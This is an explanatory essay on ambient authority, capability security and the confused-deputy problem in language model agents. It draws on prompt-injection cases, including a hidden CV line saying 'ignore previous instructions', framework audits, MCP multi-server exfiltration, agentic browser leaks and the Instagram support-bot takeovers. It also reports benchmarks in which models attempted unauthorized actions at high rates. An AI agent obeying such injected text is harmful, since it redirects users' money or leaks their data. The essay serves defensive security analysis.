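# Ambient authority in language model agents: when text in the context window confers power

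## Ambient authority, capabilities and the language model agent

In computer security, a program has ambient authority when it can act on a file, an account or a device merely by naming it and the operation to perform. Permission comes from the program's surroundings, usually the user account under which it runs, and the request does not include who granted the power or for what purpose. Most everyday software works like this. When a word processor saves a document, it gives the operating system a file name, and the operating system checks whether the account's owner may write to that file, but has no way to check whether the owner asked for this particular write.

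The chief alternative to ambient authority is capability security, in which a program holds references that both identify a resource and permit its use. Researchers have worked on it since the 1960s, mostly for operating systems and programming languages. Language model agents have renewed interest in it. In these systems, a large language model reads text and chooses actions, such as running a command or sending an email, and the surrounding software carries them out. An agent often works with its user's own logins, but the text that guides it comes partly from the user and partly from web pages, files and messages that strangers wrote. Some of that text can therefore influence how the agent uses the user's access. How much capability security could help depends on how text comes to confer power, and the underlying problem predates language models.

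### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In the late 1970s Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, offered its users a compiler. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what went wrong with it, in what Hardy calls a nearly true story. The compiler was stored in the directory SYSX as (SYSX)FORT, and anyone who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had altered the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to (SYSX)STAT, a file in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.

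SYSX also held the billing records, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. A user learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler asked the operating system to open that file for writing. The operating system found the compiler's home files license and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Every check passed correctly. The user had the right to run the compiler and choose an output file, the compiler had the right to write in SYSX, and the operating system applied its rule as designed. Yet together these steps produced a write that the operators never meant to allow. Hardy argues that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the operators who gave it the license, and had no way to specify which authority it was using for which file. A program in this position is a deputy.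 It becomes a *confused deputy* when someone leads it to use one party's authority for another party's purpose.

The obvious repairs all fail. The compiler could have refused to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could have refused to write to the directory SYSX, but nobody had thought of that name when programmers wrote that part of the compiler, and some users with proper access to the directory might have wanted their output there. It could have refused to write to (SYSX)BILL in particular, but then someone would have had to amend the compiler whenever another sensitive file was added to the directory. Hardy adds that the code that wrote the debugging output was correct when programmers finished it and became wrong later, when the engineers added the license. To notice this, a reviewer would have had to examine every situation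 in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare tried to fix this with a new system call that let a program "switch hats", or choose which of its two authorities to use for a request. The compiler could then ask to open (SYSX)BILL on the user's authority alone, and the request would fail, as it should. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and other things besides files needed protection. The rules for opening a file had also grown, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they took fourteen ANDs and ORs.

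In a capability system, the operators would have given the compiler a direct reference that let it write only to the statistics file. The user would have passed it a second reference, to the file meant for debugging output. Each reference both identifies a file and permits writing to it, so the compiler needs no file names. A user without access to (SYSX)BILL has no reference to pass on, and knowing the file's name does not provide one.

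Many retellings simplify the story by giving the compiler permission to write the billing file itself. In Hardy's version, the compiler's license covered a whole directory, although it needed to write only one file there. A license limited to that file would have protected the bills, but Hardy points out that a user could still have typed (SYSX)STAT and destroyed the statistics. Narrowing a deputy's power limits the damage from confusion but does not prevent the confusion.

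### Names, lists and references

At Tymshare, the user supplied the name of a file and the operators granted the permission to write to it, and the two reached the operating system separately. *Designation* means picking out which resource an action is to affect, and a file name is one kind of designator. *Authority* is the ability to affect a resource, directly or indirectly. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained* (2003), distinguish it from permission, which covers only what a program may do to resources it can access directly.

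Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) illustrates the difference between permission and authority with a standard Unix command. An ordinary user has no permission to modify the system's password file, but does have permission to run a command that can, and so has the authority to change a password. The command also has permission to delete the whole file, but running it does not give the user the authority to do so. Authority, the wider notion, is the relevant one for agents because a language model cannot access anything directly.

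An *access control list* is a record, attached to a resource, of who may do what to it. When a program requests access, the operating system checks the list for the account the program is running under. Every mainstream operating system did some version of this when Habitat Chronicles surveyed them. A program can therefore do whatever the person running it can do. A word processor could encrypt all of its user's files, and the access control system would allow it because the user has permission to change them.

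A *capability* is an unforgeable reference that both designates a resource and authorizes its use. A reference is unforgeable if a program cannot make one up for something it doesn't already have access to. File names are forgeable because anyone can type any string. C++ pointers are forgeable too, because a programmer can turn an arbitrary number into a memory address. Object references in a memory-safe language such as Java are unforgeable. A capability also fixes the kind of access, so a reference for reading a file and a reference for writing to it are different capabilities.

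Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user's command shell passes the program cp two strings. cp has to look up those names and open the files itself, so it needs the power to read and write any file its user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files first and passes the program cat two open channels to them. Those channels are all the authority cat needs for the job, although Unix still runs it with the user's full power.

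Miller, Yee and Shapiro argue in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) that access control lists and capabilities differ in ways that a table of permissions doesn't show. In a table with a row for each program or person and a column for each resource, an access control list is a column and a program's collection of capabilities is a row, so the two seem to record the same facts. But the table leaves out how programs refer to resources and how the permissions change over time, they argue. They list seven properties on which real systems differ, two of which are directly relevant to the compiler.

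A system has the property *no designation without authority* if designating a resource always conveys the authority to use it. Access control lists cannot have this property. Each list is stored with its resource and refers to users, so programs need a separate set of names to refer to resources, and those names carry no authority. In a system with the property, a user cannot name the billing file to the compiler without already having access to it. Miller and colleagues conclude that the common attack, in which a malicious party designates a resource it has no right to, "simply cannot occur" in such a system. However, a formal proof shows that capabilities do not stop every confused deputy.

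A system has the property *no ambient authority* if a program must select which authority to use for each access. Miller and colleagues define ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a person walks up to a door and it either opens or stays shut. With keys, the compiler could keep one for writing bills and accept another from the user for debugging output. It would then be safe as long as it used each key only for its own purpose. But the keys are still separate from the doors, and a compiler that tried every key until one fitted would repeat the mistake in Hardy's story. The property therefore makes confusion avoidable but does not prevent it. The program must still keep track of what each key is for, which it can do only if it receives the key in a context that makes the purpose clear.

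The first property implies the second. If a requester cannot designate a resource without including the authority to use it, then the requester selects that authority by designating the resource.

### Passing, weakening and withdrawing access

Programs need to share authority, and much of the argument about capabilities concerns what happens when one program passes a reference to another. Suppose a program called Alice holds references to a printer, Bob, and a document, Carol. Alice sends Bob a print request that includes the reference to Carol, and Bob can now read Carol. Alice needed both references because in an object-capability system, the kind Miller and colleagues defend, messages travel only along references. Two groups of programs with no reference between them can never acquire one on their own, so a designer can keep Bob from reading Carol by making sure that nothing with access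 to Carol has a path to Bob.

Habitat Chronicles lists only three ways for a program to get a reference to a resource. The program can receive the reference in a message, create the resource itself, or be given the reference by its own creator at the start. It cannot get a reference by learning the resource's name.

*Attenuation* means passing on a weaker version of a capability. Alice places a small program in front of a file and gives Bob a reference only to that program. If the program handles read requests and has no code for writing or deleting, Bob has read-only access, whatever access Alice has. Alice can also stack such programs. If she has a capability to a whole file system, she can use one program to narrow it to a single folder and another to make that folder read-only, without anyone having to edit a central list of permissions.

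Capability systems can also support *revocation*, ending access that someone granted earlier, though this looks harder because nobody else can remove a reference once Bob holds it. Critics of capabilities concluded that access in such systems must last for ever, and Miller and colleagues reply with a method that David Redell described in 1974. Instead of giving Bob a reference to Carol, Alice creates a linked pair of forwarders, F and R. She gives F to Bob and keeps R. Whatever Bob sends to F goes through R to Carol, so F works for Bob just as Carol would. To end Bob's access, Alice tells R to stop forwarding. R then drops its reference to Carol, and Bob's messages to F no longer reach her.

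The critics were right that Bob will always hold F, but F no longer gives him access to Carol. If Bob had passed F to a fourth program, Ted, then Ted loses access at the same moment, and Alice needs no information about Ted for this to happen. Alice does have to plan for revocation in advance, because if she had given Bob a direct reference to Carol, she could not have limited or withdrawn it later.

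### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, makes it an agent by assembling what the model reads, running the actions it requests and storing the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on the user's computer.

Suppose the user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README file. The harness builds a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a note on the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. The tools include a shell for running commands and may include others that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking models to outside services. The model responds with either an answer or a *tool call*, which is structured text that names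 a tool and supplies its arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls the shell with the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer text back to the model. The cycle repeats, possibly hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call. If the user replies, the harness resends the conversation with the reply added.

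The *context window* is all the text that the model reads when it produces its next output. Bolin uses the term for the limit on that text and the output combined, and people use it for both the space and its contents. By the end of a long task, the window may hold the user's words and the contents of dozens of files and web pages in one sequence.

The power to act lies outside the model. A shell command takes effect because the harness runs it, usually under the user's account. A request to an email service or a bank succeeds because the harness, or a tool connected to it, attaches a credential it holds, such as a login token. The model never needs to see the credential. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that the party that chooses an action, the user who set the task, the software that holds the credentials and the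 service that receives the request may all be distinct, and that this separation brings back the confused deputy. Like Tymshare's operating system, the service receives a well-formed request with a valid credential and cannot tell from the request whose text led to it.

In Codex, the text that describes the shell tool's permissions does not grant them. At the start of a conversation, the harness inserts a message describing the sandbox, which limits the files and network connections the shell tool may use. The message helps the model avoid commands that would fail. Deleting it would not lift the limits, and a forged message announcing wider ones would not widen them, because the enforcement happens outside the text. The sandbox covers only the shell that Codex provides. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits, and if one of them enforces none, only the model's choice of arguments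 restrains it.

Outside text can influence that choice. *Prompt injection* is text from a third party that steers a model towards something its user did not ask for. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model may do so. David C calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses the plain term more broadly, for the practice of mixing instructions with untrusted content in one prompt and then trusting the result as if a firm boundary separated them.

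In SQL injection, the older attack that the title refers to, text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can prevent this completely by sending the command and the typed values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. That separation isn't possible in a language model, which predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the tokens so far, with no built-in distinction between instructions and data. Training can make a model favour its user's instructions, and marking outside content can make an attack harder, but David C doubts that such measures will ever eliminate the vulnerability and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". David C therefore advises putting most of the effort into ordinary, non-model safeguards that limit what the system can do, and passes on the rule of thumb that a model's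 privileges should drop to those of whichever party's information it is processing. An agent reading email from strangers would then have only the powers one would give to strangers.

A language model agent closely resembles Hardy's compiler, with one important difference. The compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, each with a fixed purpose. It lacked only a way to express those purposes to the operating system, which a pair of capabilities would have provided. An agent has no such division, because the same model produces every tool call from the same text, and the purpose of each call also comes from that text. Even if the agent holds one capability from the operators and another from the user, each carefully labelled, an injected sentence may still lead the model to use the wrong one. Capabilities can limit what the agent is able to use, but they cannot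 ensure that the model uses each one for its labelled purpose.

### Three ways in which text confers power

Text in the context window can relate to an agent's power in three different ways. The claim that whoever controls the context window holds the agent's powers is roughly true as a warning, but it conflates the three.

In the most common case, text selects among powers the harness already holds. *ToolFence* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do with their tools, gives the example of a payment tool that accepts a recipient and an amount. A simple list of approved tools can record that the agent may send money but not to whom, so once the tool is listed, the model can fill in any recipient, including one it has just read in a stranger's message. The message supplies a designator, as the user at Tymshare supplied the string (SYSX)BILL, and the harness supplies the authority.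 The authority is ambient because the tool call names an operation and a recipient, while the permission comes from the surroundings. Removing the payment tool would prevent the theft but also the payments the user wants. Hardy's remedy would require the system to tie the recipient to authority from someone with the right to choose the recipient.

Text may also serve as evidence of permission. An *authorizer*, a component that decides whether a proposed action may run, infers from part of the conversation what the user has agreed to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode in which a second model does this job instead of a human clicking "approve". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes how this goes wrong. A user writes "Clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to some code. The agent then tries a force-push, which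 can overwrite the code's existing history, and the authorizer accepts the user's remark as consent. The remark does come from the user, but it does not mention force-pushing. The agent chose that command, and the remark affected whether it could run.

Text has this power only where designers let something that reads it approve actions. Claude Code also has fixed permission rules. Anthropic's documentation explains that the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries but not what the program allows. In the mode with the second model, a user can type "don't push until I review" and the authorizer will block attempts to push. That limit exists only in the conversation, so it can be lost if the harness shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a durable guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

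Finally, the context may contain a usable secret. A *bearer token* is a secret string that gives access to anyone who presents it, and many of the keys that programs use to reach online services are bearer tokens. Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all of the computer's environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep credentials in these variables, and the assistant leaked live passwords.

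Only this last case is possession in the strict sense, meaning that the holder can gain access by presenting the thing itself. A working password copied to another computer still opens the account, with or without a language model, provided the service accepts it from the new machine. A stranger's message that names a payee moves no money when copied there, because no harness with a bank credential is reading it, and "Clean up the PR" permits nothing because no authorizer is evaluating it.

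Even so, a password in the context differs from the references that Miller and Shapiro describe. In their model, permissions never restrict plain data, so a program may have any number it can work out, even somebody's private key. Some capability systems represent capabilities as secret strings, but most keep references separate from data, so that reading or writing text can never produce a reference. But a model that has read a password can repeat it in any output, and the harness may send that output to a web page, a log or another agent. Clearing the context afterwards does not remove those copies, so whoever runs the service has to change the password.

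## Tools that any text in the context can call

An agent with a payment tool can pay anyone whose account number reaches its context window, unless some software checks the recipient before the money moves. Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies most of the harness ready-made, so whether this check happens often depends on the framework's defaults. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited three frameworks in June 2026 for one kind of check: LangChain together with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. By default, none of them compared the actual argument values in a model's tool call with a policy and blocked the call if the values failed.

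### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes two controls that developers often conflate. "Capability gating" determines which tools are available to the model. "Per-call authorization" determines whether a particular call may run, given its arguments, the user, and the point in the session. A developer can choose the available tools while building the agent, but the model writes the arguments while the agent is running.

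"Capability" has a looser meaning here than in capability security. A refund tool, for example, designates only an operation, and the model fills in the amount, the account and the order.

The frameworks check the form of what the model writes. A tool's schema may require the account to be a string and the amount to be a number. But `acct_ATTACKER_999`, the invented account in the audit's tests, passes this check because it is a string. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool's name in a table, usually check the form of the arguments, and run the tool. They require human approval only if the developer adds that step. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has two further limits, a list of permitted actions and a Stripe key that the developer can restrict to certain kinds of operation. Within those limits, it forwards the amount,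 the customer and the other details as the model wrote them.

Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain tools to a mock merchant account and gave the framework a fixed model output that redirected the merchant's payouts to the attacker. LangChain's default path made the change, and a companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit covers public source code at particular versions, and Stripe's servers may make further checks that it did not examine. It shows that developers have to write their own check, but it does not count how many working agents lack one.

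The gap matters only if models make such calls. In a companion benchmark of 27 models, the twelve cheaper ones, suited to high-volume work, attempted the unauthorized action 60% of the time on average, against 19% for the fifteen flagship models. Rates ranged from 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for gpt-4o-mini. The wording of the injected text also made a large difference. When it presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required, glm-4.7's rate rose from 28% to 100%. These were attempts in a sandbox, and one author wrote the single-turn scenarios used to compare wordings. Still, a developer who relies on the model to refuse depends on a refusal rate that varies widely with the model and the attacker's wording.

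Mellafe Zuvic's fix is ScopeGate, an authorizer that contains no language model and checks each proposed call before it reaches the tool. The tool must appear in the operator's policy, and any restricted argument, such as an account, must be on a list of approved values. A payment must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling. Where the policy requires it, the call must also include a key that guards against running the same action twice. ScopeGate denies any call that fails a check or causes an error.

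The operator writes this policy, and no model output may enter it, even during drafting. Injected text can change the account in a proposed call but not the list of approved accounts. If the model could add to the list, the same injected text could corrupt both the call and the list.

ScopeGate denied all 48 hand-built attempts to get past it, including some that used look-alike characters or misspelled tool names. The same tests had found a flaw in an earlier prototype, which let the special value "not a number" through its payment ceiling. Mellafe Zuvic also had another model attack ScopeGate over 40 rounds and told it why each refused attempt had failed. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed. ScopeGate allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests are small, but the results aren't surprising, because exact matching against a short list is simple.

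A bigger limitation is that such a list can't express everything authorization depends on. Mellafe Zuvic's definition of authorization includes who is asking and in what session, but ScopeGate's published procedure uses the session only for the key that guards against repeated actions. If a stranger's email led the agent to issue a refund below the ceiling to an approved account, the call would pass every test. Hardy's compiler would have had the same weakness even with a narrower license.

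### Four servers in one session

The audit examined single calls to single tools. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project observes on its blog that users routinely connect an agent to several tool servers at once. The harness then merges the servers' tools into one list for the model. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that if two servers offer tools with the same name, the name alone does not identify which server's tool the model is calling.

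*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post from the software security company Semgrep, describes an agent connected to four servers, for files, a database, email and a shell. Suppose the user is an office manager. The file server can read and change documents in the manager's home folder. The database server can query customer records, the email server can search the manager's mailbox and send messages from it, and the shell server can run commands under the manager's account. The manager had a good reason to approve each server. During the session, the agent's authority is the union of what all four can do, and the model can use any part of it at any step.

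One morning the manager asks for a summary of the night's mail. The model calls the email search tool, and the harness adds the messages to the context. One is from a stranger, who needed only the manager's email address to send it and who claims that dealing with the mail requires running a certain command. If the model complies, it calls the shell tool. The harness finds the tool on its list and passes the command to the shell server, which runs it because the manager authorized the agent to run commands.

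The other servers can also bring in text written by strangers. A home folder contains downloaded documents, a customer database contains whatever customers typed into forms, and a shell command can print a web page. Text from any of the four servers can therefore lead to a call on any of the four. The manager approved four servers but was never asked about the sixteen routes from text to action that this opened, twelve of which cross from one server to another. A fifth server would raise the total to twenty-five.

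The agent can do more than the union of what its servers can do separately. If the file server can read a private document and the email server can send a message, the agent can send the document to a stranger, which neither server could do alone. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, discuss a case of this kind that the security company Snyk reported. The agent fetched a web page through one server, and text on the page led it to read a local file through another server and send the contents out through the first. Each call was valid. A rule that text from the network must not authorize reading a file and sending it away would have stopped the leak, but Zheng and colleagues argue that no component is responsible for that rule. One server's developers look after network access, the other's look after files, and the harness chooses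 among tools.

To find out how common such gaps are, Zheng and colleagues translated the specifications of five agent protocols, including MCP, into formal models. A program searched the models for sequences of steps that break a security property. It found 35 problems in the individual specifications and 30 more that appeared only when protocols were combined. Many of the properties were the researchers' own view of what the protocols ought to guarantee, so not every finding is a breach of a written requirement. The 30 failures are better evidence that responsibility was left unassigned than that the software was faulty.

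The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, is designed to keep servers apart. Under its design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the conversation stays with the host, the application containing the harness. This protects the mailbox from the shell server's code. But the results from all the servers enter the same context window, and there the protocol leaves protection to the host. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) quotes the specification as stating that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". The July 2026 version of the protocol says that a human "SHOULD" be able to refuse tool calls, which in technical standards is a recommendation and not a requirement ("MUST").

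MCP uses the OAuth standard to establish whether a user may use a server, but as Semgrep points out, OAuth cannot establish whether a particular operation, prompted by a particular piece of text, should have access to a given resource. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) describes servers that check even less, treating all calls as equally trusted once a user has authorized them. A different agent that can reach such a server over the network can then use the same access.

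The union can also grow without the user's knowledge. GitHub's official server offers over 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), and almost all harnesses automatically enable new tools when a server adds them. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) proposes that the harness verify a server's signed credentials before admitting it, then restrict it to a fixed list of tools. This would prevent servers from adding tools without the user's knowledge, but the manager's email could still trigger any tool on the approved lists. Semgrep proposes limiting permissions to a single task, so an agent summarizing mail would have no shell access.

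### A browser that is already logged in

A web browser accumulates authority without any tool servers. When a user logs in to a site, the browser receives a cookie, a small piece of data that it attaches to later requests to that site. The site accepts those requests because of the cookie, whatever prompted them. Attackers exploited this long before language models. In *cross-site request forgery*, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, which accepts it because the visitor is logged in there.

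Browsers also enforce a *same-origin policy*, which prevents a script on one site from freely reading content from another. An agentic browser adds a language model that reads pages, follows links and fills in forms for the user. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes tests of several such browsers, which it does not name because the vendors declined to coordinate on disclosure. When a user asked for a summary of a malicious page, text on that page could lead the agent to collect private data from another site where the user was logged in and send it to an outsider. The page's own scripts could not have done this, but the agent could because its requests automatically carried the user's cookies, which gave it the user's access.

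Trail of Bits classifies these failures by how data moves. Untrusted text and private data from the user's accounts can enter the chat, and data from the chat can be sent to the wider internet. The chat can also alter the user's accounts or browsing state. In one test, a page caused the agent to log the user in to an attacker's account, where the user might then enter private information. Most of the harm comes from combinations of these flows. Untrusted text alone can mislead the user, but stealing data also requires private data in the chat and a way to send it out.

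Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, compared seven agentic browsers and found that their rules about what the agent may read and do vary widely. In the least restrictive, a malicious site could use a successful injection to make the agent bypass the same-origin policy and steal content from other sites. But as Lee, Keum and colleagues note in *Site Isolation is Dead*, these agents often have to work across the boundaries that browsers use to separate sites, because users' tasks involve more than one site.

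The quickest remedy Trail of Bits suggests is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser with none of the user's cookies. An attacker who injects text then has no logins to exploit, but the agent loses much of its appeal because it can no longer use the sites where the user has accounts.

For the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the chat. The browser would record the origin of every page and file that enters the context. With no origins on record, the agent could make requests freely. With one, it could contact only that site. With two or more, it could make no requests, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output. The rule is severe, since an agent that had read prices at two shops could not then place an order at either.

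Even this rule does not prevent leaks within a single site. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a direct message containing instructions. When the user asked their agent for a summary, it followed those instructions and leaked information from the account. The proposed rule would stop the agent from sending that information to another site, but the agent could still make requests to Instagram, and Trail of Bits notes that an agent can leak the information through Instagram's own chat.

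### The Instagram account takeovers

A much larger incident, also on Instagram, involved the company's own agent. In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could take actions such as resetting passwords, and began offering it to some people who were locked out of their accounts (Meta, 2026). About four weeks later, attackers began using Meta's AI support to take over Instagram accounts. These included the dormant Obama White House account and the accounts of the beauty retailer Sephora and a senior US Space Force official, according to Reuters' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026).

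Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the cause. People locked out of Instagram could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. A bug in what Meta calls "a separate code path" kept the system from confirming that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to strangers' addresses. A stranger who reset the password could then log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the exploitation.

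The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) record 20,225 people affected and date the breach from April 17, six weeks before Meta discovered it on May 31. The true number of hijacked accounts may be lower. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because some people who reset their passwords may have been the real owners.

Security experts told Reuters that attackers had persuaded the chatbot, and called this prompt injection. It doesn't fit the narrower definition, which requires text from a third party, because the person making the request was the assistant's own user. It does fit Hardy's description of a confused deputy, because Meta's system had the authority to reset passwords and a stranger supplied the account and the address. Meta wrote in its letter that the tool itself "functioned as intended". Meta had the best access to the facts,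 but it also had an interest in blaming a bug rather than an AI product it had just launched.

### How much of this is peculiar to language models

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) calls the failure at Meta "an ordinary engineering gap". A sceptic could say the same of everything above, since programmers have always had to check permissions and here they forgot or left the job to someone else.

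On Meta's account, the Instagram takeovers bear this out almost completely. The rule that reset links go only to the address on file was clear before anyone built the assistant. Software can enforce it by comparing two strings, without any information about the conversation. A web form connected to the same faulty code would have let attackers take over the same accounts. Stack Overflow argues that the incident does show something new, because a human support worker would have balked at a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email, and companies often rely on such discretion without writing it into software. That is plausible in general, but Meta's letter describes a software check that failed. Human discretion also fails. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scams that used to target people now target agents.

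The framework audit supports the objection only in part. Mellafe Zuvic traces the principle that software should check every use of authority to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder. For a merchant with one payout account, a list containing only that account solves the problem. The problem is harder for an assistant that pays its user's bills, because no list written beforehand can include a supplier whose first invoice arrived today. The assistant should take the account number from that invoice, which a stranger wrote. In conventional accounting software, the programmer decides which field supplies the number, whereas a model may take it from anything in its context. A useful check would therefore have to establish where the number came from and whether the user meant to pay that supplier.

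The objection is weakest for the four servers, since each of them checks what the manager may do. A conventional program with the same four logins would have the same combined powers, but its programmer would have fixed which results lead to which actions, so a sentence in an email could not add a step. Ordinary precautions still help, such as leaving the shell out of any session that reads mail. If the manager needs both mail and the shell in one session, though, the shell server cannot reject a command for coming from a stranger's email, because the tool call does not include the command's source.

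The browser attacks fall between these cases. Reusing cookies was a familiar mistake that developers know how to fix, and Trail of Bits presents its findings as old vulnerabilities returning. Running the agent without the user's logins would stop the thefts from other sites. The Instagram direct message is different, because the user wanted the agent to read it. Websites can prevent the corresponding script attack by separating instructions from data, as they do for SQL injection, but language models lack that separation.

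## Role labels and claims of identity

Language models have no built-in separation between instructions and data, so developers try to train one into them. The harness gives each piece of context a role label that marks it as coming from the system, the user, the model or a tool, and the developer trains the model to give some roles more weight than others. This ranking is called the *instruction hierarchy*. Under it, the model should treat a sentence typed by the office manager as a request, but if the same sentence arrives in a stranger's email, as the output of an email tool, the model should treat it only as information.

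### How a label reaches the model

A harness sends the model's provider a list of messages, each with a type. Software then turns this list into a single sequence of tokens, in which special tokens separate the messages and show their roles (He, Chen et al., 2026, *When Context Gets Root*). OpenAI's interfaces give tool outputs their own type, while Anthropic's puts them inside user messages, in blocks marked as tool results.

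A special token has its own entry in the model's vocabulary, and providers can stop typed text from turning into one. Someone who types an imitation of the user's marker then produces only ordinary tokens. In that narrow sense, a role label can be as unforgeable as a capability. But the application chooses what text goes under the label. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, defines the user role as input from end users "or a catch-all for data we want to provide". Developers may also put messages that no model wrote under the model's own label.

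The Model Spec gives every instruction a level of "authority", meaning precedence over other instructions, not the ability to affect a resource. OpenAI's fixed "root" rules come first, followed by system messages, developer messages, user messages and a set of default guidelines. Tool outputs, quoted text, file attachments and the model's own earlier messages are below all of these, at a level called "No Authority". The model should treat any instructions in them as information. This is the wording of October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to the treatment of tool outputs.

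The rule has a large exception, because instructions with authority can delegate some of it to a tool output. A user may do this explicitly, by asking the model to follow the steps on a company wiki, or implicitly. For example, when someone asks a coding agent to add a feature, OpenAI expects the agent to follow the project's README and AGENTS files, which often contain instructions for contributors. To judge how far such delegation extends, the model should consider which tool call produced the text and how much the user probably knows about it. An AGENTS file in the current folder therefore deserves more trust than a stray file among the downloads, and a random web page deserves none.

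All three of those texts arrive under the tool label, so even a model that reads labels perfectly cannot use the label to decide which of them to obey. The user label can also cover text that the user did not write. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article whose last line is an instruction to search the user's email and forward any matches to a stranger. The model is supposed to notice that the user may not have written that line, and ask.

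### A preference and a permission

The instruction hierarchy is a learned preference. When a model ignores an instruction in a tool output, the role label is one of many influences on its response. The instruction's wording is another, so an attacker who fails with one wording can try a different one. Codex's sandbox, by contrast, applies its rules outside the model, where the wording of a request makes no difference.

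OpenAI does not present the hierarchy as a guarantee. It acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models do not yet fully follow the spec, and in a guide to prompt injections it calls robustness against such attacks "a hard, open problem". Even a low failure rate matters when an attacker can try many times. If each injection had an independent 2% chance of working, an attacker who planted fifty would have a 64% chance of at least one success.

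A model acting on a preference can do things that a fixed permission can't, for example judge whether a line in a README serves the user's task. The Model Spec also includes something closer to a permission. For longer tasks, the user and the model should agree on a "scope of autonomy", which can list the allowed tools, a spending limit and a deadline. OpenAI compares this to capability-based security. The comparison works if the platform enforces the scope, as the Model Spec envisages, but not if the scope is just another instruction in the context that only the model reads.

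### Judging the speaker by the sound of the text

When a model obeys a command hidden in a web page, it may have registered that the text came from a tool and obeyed anyway, or it may have processed the text as if the user had written it. Its behaviour looks the same in both cases. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tried to distinguish the two by examining models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes for each token.

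Ye and colleagues took non-conversational web text and wrapped each passage in five labels in turn: system, user, tool, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. They then trained a simple classifier, which they call a role probe, to predict the label from the model's activations. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only the label's effect. Given a new token, the probe returns a probability for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness".

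They then ran 200 real conversations through four models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Nemotron-3 and Qwen3-30B-A3B. When they put the users' words under the tool label, Userness should have fallen to about zero, but it stayed between 76% and 88%, and the probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%. Labels also had little effect on the model's own reasoning. In a sample conversation about gardening, the probe for gpt-oss-20b gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as the user's. For system text, the main cue was position. The probability of the system role fell as the text went on, and inserting system labels did not restore it.

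This confusion about roles also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues asked an agent to summarize web pages that contained a hidden command to upload a secret file. They kept the command fixed and varied the text around it in 212 ways. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time when the command's Userness was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest. Variations that simply stated that the user was speaking made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness.

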